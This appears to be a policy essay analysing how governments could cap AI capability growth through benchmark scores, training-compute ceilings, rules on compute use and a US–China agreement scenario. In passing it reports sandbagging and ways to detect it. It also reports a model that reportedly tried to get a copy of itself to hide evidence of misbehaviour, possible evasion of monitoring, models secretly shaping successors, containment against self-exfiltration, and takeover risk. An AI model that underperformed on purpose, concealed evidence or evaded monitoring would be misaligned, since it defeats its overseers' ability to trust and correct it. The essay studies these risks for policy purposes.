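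A company could also train the model to fail, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project suggests two ways to catch this. Testers could give the model extra training on the tasks it fails, since a hidden ability should return much faster than a new one can develop. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks these methods would probably work but reports no test of either. The second seems promising against a company, as long as the auditors see all the records, because the company would need code and staff to train the model to fail.

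It would be less useful against a model that underperformed without being told to. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that testers cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

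Secret or newly written questions are a better-tested remedy, but they address inflated scores and don't stop a model from failing on purpose. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's figures by the consultancy noze. Some of the drop might be because the new flaws are harder to exploit.

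A yearly limit on capability growth would also need one body to hold a common set of secret tests and run them on every company's models, including those from rival countries. Anthropic has built its own version of the Epoch index from hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation. Too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's. If every company did this, each would have its own scale.

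### Saturated tests and sudden jumps

Once a model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can't measure how much better the next model is. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a model 15 index points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 96%, and one 22 points above it about 99%. That seven-point gap, a full year's allowance, would appear as a rise of about three percentage points. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

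The index deals with this by adding harder benchmarks and linking them to the old ones through models tested on both. It has kept working as individual tests became too easy, but no government has used it to decide whether a company may develop a model. It also needs a steady supply of hard tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that got nearly full marks on everything would have no official score until somebody wrote harder questions. A cap would therefore need a rule that treats such a model as above the ceiling.

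Capability also rises unevenly. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored six points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier. That increase would have used 86% of a seven-point allowance, but the next record, in March 2025, was only two points higher. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change", but Astra's index score of 167 was within the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted for early September, about 162 to 171. A jump that seems dramatic on one test can therefore be consistent with steady growth overall.

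*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, shows how to detect a rapid acceleration from scores over time. This method could help governments notice that a cap was failing, but only after companies had built the models. A developer also cannot know a model's score before training it. If the score is above the ceiling, the company already has a forbidden model that it could use or that thieves could steal.

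Testing a model at intervals during training would reduce how far it overshoots the cap, since the company could stop as the model approached it. AI Futures Project also wants companies to prepare plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. Nobody has tried either measure under a binding cap. A limit on training compute avoids part of this difficulty, because a company can calculate how much compute a run will use before starting it.

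### General and dangerous capability

A general score can miss the abilities that governments fear most. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly to design viruses could stay far below the limit. The limit might also block a model that was much better than its predecessor at mathematics or translation but no more dangerous.

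A single release within the yearly limit can also cross an important threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored about six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index, so the seven-point annual cap in the example above would have allowed it. But its success rate on ExploitGym, another test of turning software flaws into attacks, was 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for Sol, and OpenAI placed it in the highest risk category for cyberattacks under the company's own safety policy.

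Separate ceilings for dangerous skills would address this more directly. Epoch AI publishes a cyber index, which includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. But Epoch will calculate a score for a single field from as few as two benchmarks, so these scores may be less reliable. AI Futures Project suggests an index focused on AI R&D automation, because a model that speeds up research can make later growth harder to control. It would use the results mainly to adjust rules on how companies use their computers.

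Governments could also look at how much research AI is already doing. OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI activity for every workday of human effort in its research organisation by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI thinks publishing such figures should eventually be mandatory. The figures would cover internal models that don't appear on public leaderboards, but hours of activity are a poor measure of progress because an agent can run all day and achieve little.

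AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit risk rather than capability. Outside experts would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum allowed. Unlike a cap on test scores, this would let a company with strong safeguards advance faster than a careless one. But the estimates would be much more subjective than benchmark results, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors to find their models safe. OpenAI has asked governments for an intermediate approach, with common ways to measure progress and shared safety standards that determine when development should slow or stop.

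## Can limits on training compute hold growth to a chosen rate?

A developer can calculate the compute needed to train an ordinary language model in advance. It is about six times the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses at any one moment) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit capability itself, but they chose compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because a new model's abilities are so hard to predict.

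Compute also depends on a chip industry with very few essential suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, whereas anyone can copy software across a border in seconds. Memory speed and the links between chips also affect what a developer can train. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered using these factors as the main trigger for a limit but found them too complex and variable.

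More compute raises capability fairly steadily as long as the methods stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the effect from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. On average, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units on the paper's scale, or about 9 to 11 points on the Epoch index. But methods improve, so a compute limit that isn't adjusted for this gets looser every year.

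### Fixed, rising and falling ceilings

Suppose algorithms become *a* times more efficient each year, and governments want effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow by no more than *g* times. The ceiling on training compute must then change each year by a factor of

*g* / *a*

If governments let effective compute double each year (*g* = 2) while algorithms become three times more efficient (*a* = 3), the ceiling on training compute must fall by a third a year. If algorithms become six times more efficient, it must fall by two thirds. The ceiling can rise only if *g* is greater than *a*.

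The table shows the result after three years as a multiple of the starting level. The first row assumes that, without a limit, training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, in line with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of four to five.

| Ceiling | Training compute | Effective compute if *a* = 3 | Effective compute if *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | about 2,500 | about 20,000 |
| Doubles each year | 8 | 216 | 1,728 |
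| Fixed | 1 | 27 | 216 |
| Falls by a third each year | 0.30 | 8 | 64 |
| Falls by two thirds each year | 0.04 | 1 | 8 |

A fixed ceiling would still let effective compute grow at least 27-fold in three years. Misjudging *a* would also have large effects. If governments want effective compute to double each year and think *a* is 3, they will cut the ceiling by a third a year. If *a* is really 6, effective compute will quadruple each year instead. If they think *a* is 6 and it is really 3, growth will stop completely.

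### How fast algorithms improve

To estimate *a*, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first uses each Llama family to estimate how much a model's score rises with extra compute. It then subtracts this effect from the improvement in frontier models and counts the rest as algorithmic progress. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, but this depends heavily on which Llama family is used in the first step.

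| Model family | Estimate of *a* | 95% range | Yearly change in the ceiling for *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 | 2 to 10 | Down 60% |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 | 1 to 10 | Down 50% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 | 7 to 50 | Down 90% |

At the two ends of the full range, the ceiling could double every year or would have to fall by 96%. Each family contains only four models, and the researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result because it differs so much from earlier work. When they track the most efficient algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, they estimate that efficiency improves about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. A 2024 study by some of the same researchers found about threefold, and Scher and colleagues use that figure. All these estimates assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers did not have enough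 data to test. This gap is serious because a ceiling applies to the largest runs.

On the central estimate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were fixed, compared with the actual trend of 0.55. On the Epoch index, 0.3 units is about 7 to 9 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale, which is close to the cap of seven points a year discussed above. So governments that wanted to halve the pace could stop training runs from getting bigger. Allowing effective compute only to double each year would be much stricter, limiting growth to about three points a year. But the estimate is so uncertain that a fixed ceiling on training compute could allow anything from 2 to 15 points a year, and growth would not slow at the top of that range.

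Governments therefore can't write a schedule of cuts into a treaty and never revise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to adjust the limit. Regulators would lower it when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model needed. This seems the most practical approach, but it brings back some of the measurement problems that a compute limit was meant to avoid. Regulators would also always be acting after a developer had made a discovery. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

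### Three proposed sets of limits

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a full treaty text to accompany the plan for a single global laboratory. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute but writes in a personal capacity. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates their agreement more briefly.

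| | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the limit | Nobody may possess or use them | None existed when he wrote | Use continues, with further training limited to 10²³ FLOP |
| Speed at which a model may run | No limit | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed limit |

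Two of these proposals forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one from Miotti in November 2023 and one from Scher and colleagues in November 2025. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the later limit is looser, because training with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to training with nine times as much compute in 2023. Miotti's proposal also bans possessing and using larger systems, not just developing them, which would have made GPT-4 illegal everywhere the treaty applied.

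Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that companies had already trained above their limit by mid-2025, some of which anyone can download. Governments could not realistically stop people from using these models, but they could stop large modifications, which is why the proposal has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. A developer anywhere in the coalition planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Smaller runs would need no permission. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

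Countries have agreed before to limits below what they had already built. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of a number that leaves little room for argument. But the capability that a developer can get from their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP grows each year, unlike the explosive power of a kiloton. At a threefold yearly gain, a training run at their limit would match one at Aguirre's present limit after a little over six years, and at a sixfold gain, after less than four.

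None of the three proposals is a growth cap as written. Miotti wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, as do Scher and colleagues, and both proposals set limits well below the frontier. Aguirre's limit left companies some room to grow in March 2025, though not for long if training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year. Governments could turn any of the proposals into a growth cap by starting the limit near the current frontier and then adjusting it by *g*/*a*.

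They would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and developers increasingly use these for training. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, which leaves unclear how to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. Scher and colleagues would count operations both as performed and as converted to 16-bit equivalents, then use the higher total. A developer then couldn't reduce its count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

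### Who could revise the limits

Miotti's treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Members would also negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust the thresholds. The treaty doesn't specify how fast the limits should fall as algorithms improve, or how members would vote. Aguirre also wants an international agency, which would agree on limits with member states. It could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers offered something like a mathematical proof of safety.

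An annual meeting may be too slow. If *a* is 3, a ceiling left unchanged between two meetings allows three times as much effective compute by the second one. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. But that threshold only triggers extra duties for developers, so governments might be less willing to delegate a decision that could shut down a company's main project.

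Scher and colleagues propose the fastest procedure for changing a threshold. The director-general of a technical body could change one immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, each with a veto.

If the director-general lowers the ceiling and one power objects, the old ceiling returns after a month, and better algorithms keep increasing the capability it allows. This favors whichever country wants faster growth. Governments could reverse the default by writing a yearly cut into the agreement and requiring both powers' consent to skip it. This would protect a growth cap much better, although a country that expected to fall behind might refuse to sign.

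The two powers may also have selfish reasons to disagree about where to set the limit. A low limit removes much of the benefit of owning more chips but leaves the benefit of better algorithms. The United States would therefore give up more than China, at least while American companies have far more computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under their proposed agreement.

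### What a limit on one training run can miss

Developers now do much of their training after pretraining, the initial stage. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and software adjusts its weights to make successful approaches more likely. A compute limit has to count the attempts as well as the adjustments, because the attempts can take most of the chips' time. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, their limit on further training would allow an extra 2.5%. As worded, that limit applies to each run, so a developer might try several runs in a row. Inspectors could refuse permission, but it would be simpler to add up the compute from all the runs, as Aguirre does.

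Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may need little compute of its own, but the developer could not have produced it without the large one. Aguirre would add the compute of both models together, so a student that took 10²⁵ FLOP and learned from a teacher that took 9 × 10²⁶ would count as 9.1 × 10²⁶. This works if developers honestly report which models they distilled from, but an inspector might not be able to tell where a developer got its training text, because text from a large model looks much like any other text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also leaves out distilled models, so a developer with access to a strong teacher could improve faster than the estimates of *a* above suggest.

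Heavy use of compute at inference is a larger problem, because it lets a company get better answers from a model without training it any further. The index's own forecast, which extended the trend up to September 2024 by a year, was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models had arrived. A limit on training would not have stopped developers from having those models use more compute on each answer.

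Aguirre proposes two further rules to deal with this. No single AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Training and inference compute would both count towards the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could then work on one problem at top speed for less than twelve days before it reached the limit. But a company could run many separate copies on different problems, and together they might do a great deal of research.

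Scher and colleagues set no such limit. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, and they warned that inference would need its own controls if this changed. OpenAI's figures for AI activity in its research organisation, given in the previous section, are crude, but they make that judgement much less safe to rely on than it was in 2025.

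Finally, developers may learn to train a large model across many small sites. The compute would still count towards the ceiling but would be harder to detect. At full speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight such clusters, each small enough on its own to escape monitoring under the agreement, could do it in about three months if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. But ordinary internet connections slow this kind of training down, and Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make it more efficient.

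### Would a compute limit slow the algorithms too?

The analysis so far has treated *a* as outside governments' control. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might reduce *a*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks for evidence on this in 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. For each innovation, it estimates the total operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and records how fast the researchers' hardware was.

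Many of the innovations took little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 80,000 times less than training DeepSeek-V3. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in many cases because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

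Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have made under different limits. About half would have remained possible if nobody could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that needed roughly 10²¹ FLOP. The share was about the same with a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

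These hypothetical limits are far stricter than those in any of the treaties. A ceiling on the largest training run does not stop a company from running thousands of smaller experiments. Half of the innovations were possible with less compute than even Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

Losing half the innovations would still slow efficiency gains. As a rough illustration, if all 36 contributed equally to efficiency, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold, and a sixfold gain about 2.4-fold. For *g* = 2, the ceiling on large training runs could then rise by 15% a year in the first case but would have to fall by 18% a year in the second. However, GPT-2-sized experiments could be combined with a frontier training programme only if inspectors could reliably tell the two apart.

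The study may understate or overstate how much compute innovation requires. It counts only the experiments in published papers and leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so an innovation may take much more compute than the study estimates. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and might look for other kinds of improvement. The study also treats major and minor advances alike, and it omits reinforcement learning and anything companies kept secret. Barnett lists most of these limitations himself. He works at MIRI and co-wrote its proposed agreement, which includes restrictions on research, so the finding suits his position.

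Compute may also matter more in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett estimates that if this continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A limit at those levels might then slow research noticeably, but it would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

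### Restricting research as well as compute

If compute limits don't slow most algorithmic progress, governments can keep lowering the limits or try to slow the progress itself. Scher and colleagues propose slowing the progress. Their agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into training across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. Some of this work would continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal to carry out, fund, publish or teach. Anyone training a model above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

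They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for them. The first is that a falling compute ceiling eventually reaches ordinary computers. If it started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell by two thirds a year, it would reach 10²² in just over four years, and inspectors would then have to watch machines that thousands of small firms can afford. Cheaper chips would make this worse. The second is that progress sometimes comes in jumps, with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The third is that somebody might find an approach to AI that needs very little compute, which a ceiling would not restrict.

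Enforcement might be easier than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and pay some of them to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Most researchers also want a legal job and a public reputation, so a ban on funding and publication would discourage many of them without surveillance.

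One strong objection is that it is often impossible to know in advance whether research will make general-purpose models better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and later made chatbots commercially useful. A strict ban would block work like this, but a looser one would let companies present capability research as safety research. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers would also be very hard to find, as Scher and colleagues admit. If AI systems could do research, the number of human experts would be a poor guide to how much research was under way.

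In the United States, a ban on publishing might also be unconstitutional. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The government invoked such rules in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would be harder for the government to defend, because so much of that research is already public and has peaceful uses.

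The strength of the argument for restricting research depends on what governments want. If they want to stop progress for decades, a compute limit without restrictions on research will probably fail, for the reasons Scher and colleagues give. If they only want to slow growth for a few years, they could let research continue and require companies to report every gain in efficiency, so that regulators know how far to lower the limit. But a company that found a way to halve the compute needed to train a model would have a good reason not to report it, since regulators would respond by halving the compute it could use.

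## Can rules on how companies use their computers and models slow growth?

A ceiling on training compute limits the size of a training run, but a company can still use the rest of its chips for small experiments or to run AI systems that do research. Governments could instead regulate how companies use all their chips and their strongest models. The AI Futures Project proposed four ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support pacing. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

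| Option | What a company would have to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Use all its compute for outside customers, or leave it idle | Companies stockpile training data for when the halt ends |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research also makes models more capable |
| Model-age rule | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Nobody agrees on when training finished |
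| Risk ceiling | Keep its assessed risk of catastrophe below a set level | Assessors get the risk wrong |

The group would start with the halt, which needs the least preparation, and then move to either the minimum shares or the model-age rule. The risk ceiling would come last, once there were competent assessors. If dangerous capabilities still seemed far off, the group might skip the halt.

### Minimum shares of compute

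A company earns money when customers use its models, but this use does little to produce better ones. The 70% minimum would therefore protect revenue while taking chips away from research. A company could try to get around it, for example by selling access to a firm that uses the model to generate training data and then buying the data back, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

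Regulators also can't reliably tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make companies publish the code and results from the 25% of compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, making the experiments less useful. The group would therefore allow some redactions and start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

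Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 70,000 for customers, 25,000 for published safety research and 5,000 for capability research, including training runs, experiments and any AI systems that work as researchers. The group assumes that a fifth of the safety compute also advances capabilities, which adds the equivalent of 5,000 chips. The company then has the equivalent of 10,000 chips for capability research, as it would under a 90% minimum for customers and no safety share. If half of the safety compute advanced capabilities, the equivalent would be 17,500 chips.

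How much this slows the company depends on how many chips it previously used for capability research. If it used 50,000, the rule cuts that by a factor of five. But the rule limits only the share of chips used for this research. If the company doubled its total chips every year, the tenth it could use for capability research would exceed 50,000 after about two years and four months. To prevent this, governments would have to keep raising the minimums or limit how many chips a company could own. The group suggests adjusting the minimums according to measured capability, which would bring back the problems of noisy scores and deliberate underperformance.

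The AI Futures Project also ran the rule through its forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group assumed that the rule began once AI could fully automate software engineering, and that 5% of compute went to capability research, with another 5% from spillover. In the model, the rule slows progress after that point, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. This is probably because a constant share slows every stage by a similar factor. A threefold slowdown would add two years to a stage that would have taken a year, but only two months to one that would have taken a month. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. The model's results depend on how quickly automated researchers would improve their successors,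 which nobody has observed.

### Using only older models for research

The model-age rule would limit which AI systems a company could use in its research, without restricting its chips. A model that finished training in January could not work on AI research until October, though the company could sell it to customers immediately. This would reverse the usual order, in which companies use their best models internally before releasing them. It would also delay when models become capable enough to sabotage research or secretly train their successors to share their goals.

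The age rule has more effect when progress is fast. If the speed-up researchers get from the best available model doubles every three months, a nine-month-old model gives them an eighth of the speed-up they would get from the newest one. If it doubles only every eighteen months, the older model gives them about 71%. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should therefore expect the rule to change very little, so they would lose little by accepting it. In the AI Futures Project's model, the age rule allows faster progress than the minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, which is closer to what the group wants.

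A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that the end of training is hard to define. Companies keep adjusting a model after its main training run. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, they couldn't fix faults in the models their researchers use, but if none did, they could keep improving an "old" model indefinitely. Regulators might allow adjustments up to a compute limit, as some of the treaty proposals do for existing models.

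The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. Sales to customers would provide some feedback, but not on how a model behaves when building another model, which may be the most important thing to know. The AI Futures Project would ideally make exceptions for testing and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. Auditors would also need to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which could be hard when the same programming assistant works on a company's website and its training code.

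### A ceiling on risk

Under the fourth option, outside assessors would estimate how likely each company is to cause an irreversible AI takeover over some coming period, and the government would limit the weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the limit by slowing down, by switching to a less efficient algorithm that was easier to monitor, or by withdrawing a model it caught trying to influence its successor. Neither the minimum shares nor the age rule would reward the last two measures.

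The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month for each company as an example. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything, and that this would carry a 75% chance of takeover. It thinks a risk ceiling could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, each incurring an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of getting through 17 months without a takeover is

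0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.60

The cumulative risk is therefore about 40%. By the same method, a 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to about 2.5% a month for each company, so the ceiling would cut that monthly risk by about three-fifths.

The total changes a great deal with the number of companies and the length of the dangerous period.

| Companies at the frontier | Total risk after 17 months | Total risk after 30 months |
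|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 26% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 57% | 78% |

If the companies' methods were so similar that either all of them would fail or none would, the total risk from three or five companies would be the same as from one. The real figure is probably between that and the risk if they failed independently. Each additional frontier company would still tend to raise the total, so it might be better to set a national limit and divide it among the companies.

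I think the 30-month column shows a bigger problem for the proposal. The regime is supposed to slow companies down, and the group estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months instead of 18, a ceiling of 1% a month would allow a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57%. The proposal therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, or companies could take more risk overall by taking longer.

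The group accepts such a high figure because it is comparing 40% with 75% rather than with zero. It set the example limit at what it thought the United States could achieve if China did not regulate adequately. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China sped up. It admits that the limit is "enormously high", and compares it with the US rule for aircraft, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1% monthly risk of permanent human disempowerment is nearly 14,000 times as high per hour.

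Critics could object that no government has the right to authorise a gamble like this on behalf of everyone, including people in other countries who have no vote. The reply that companies are already taking a bigger gamble depends on the 75% estimate and the assumption that China won't agree to slow down. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5% would expect each company to create about 0.1% of risk a month, so the ceiling would not restrict anyone. Someone who thinks an agreement with China is achievable would say the group has compared its proposal with the wrong alternative.

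Probably no one can tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.5%, either. METR's risk report on several companies, one of the closest existing examples of such an assessment, made no numerical estimates of risk. Assessors also could not check their estimates against experience, because the first failure might leave no chance to correct them. Officials could abuse this uncertainty to punish a company they disliked, which would be harder under a fixed share of compute. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for avoiding any new regulator that people are likely to misuse, and for preferring policies that have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. By those standards, the age rule looks better than either the risk ceiling or a 70% share for customers.

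All four options also need legal authority. The AI Futures Project says that the US government could require pacing today with little setup time. Another of its readers replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or capability caps, and that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, not less. This reader expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years, while the group's own members expect AI to automate coding between 2027 and 2030. A third reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, but an agency would still have to recruit auditors and write detailed rules after a quick law passed.

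### Plan A

AI Futures Project estimates that an agreement with China could gain years or even decades, compared with one year if the United States acts alone. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the fullest version of such an agreement in a year-by-year story, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

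Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the scenario in detail. Its author wrote part of the scenario and strongly supports it. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions while every other country follows its own interests. Its main steps are as follows.

| Time in the story | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Stop large-scale AI research for about six months |
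| Early 2030s | Let existing companies train stronger models in inspected data centres, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Pause at about the level of the greatest human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment |
| Around 2040 | Give AI systems final control over such things as nuclear weapons, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned |

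Before the second step, the two countries locate nearly all advanced chips and move them into data centres that both can audit. They also arrange for the newest computers to be destroyed if the deal collapses. During the pause, the plan relies mainly on containment for safety. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do, and the data centres are built to stop models from copying themselves out. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

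The shared ceiling is a growth cap without a yearly figure. Governments also try to reduce *a* in the *g*/*a* formula by holding back better algorithms, so that most of the growth comes from larger training runs. If effective compute is to double each year, training compute has to fall by a third a year when algorithms improve threefold, but it could rise by two thirds a year if algorithmic progress were held to 1.2-fold. The plan favours chips because they are easier to guard than algorithms, which a researcher can memorise and take elsewhere. With plenty of chips, developers could also use safer methods that need more compute.

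But this makes the plan depend on restraining algorithmic research, which is harder to observe than chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's supplements, acknowledges that a version that mainly limited compute could be easier to enforce. That version would look more like the training limits in earlier treaty proposals, with supervised growth added.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to slow down further. The agreement might fall apart, a secret project with a small stock of hidden chips might eventually succeed, and better technology might one day let people train dangerous systems on ordinary academic computers. Delay would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. The plan therefore aims to get the most important work done within a decade or so. The 2040 date is less firm than the title suggests,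 because Astral Codex Ten says people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems of 2040 advise doing so to be sure.

### Who decides when to advance?

Plan A's regulators would need to decide how quickly to raise the ceiling and which training methods to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has almost no procedure for making these decisions. It quotes an episode from the scenario, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety cases, because the model could gain new abilities after testers had examined it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, and American ones want a ban. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

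In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The essay objects that a treaty is supposed to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do, and that there is no reason to expect the strongest countries to decide wisely. According to the essay, the gap is probably not an accident, because any rule acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

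In a reply published with *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors told a critic that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited critics to propose something better, and argued that open research and a shared deterrent would improve on the present situation even if countries had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop countries from signing, because each would be making its economy vulnerable to the other without knowing how they would settle disputes.

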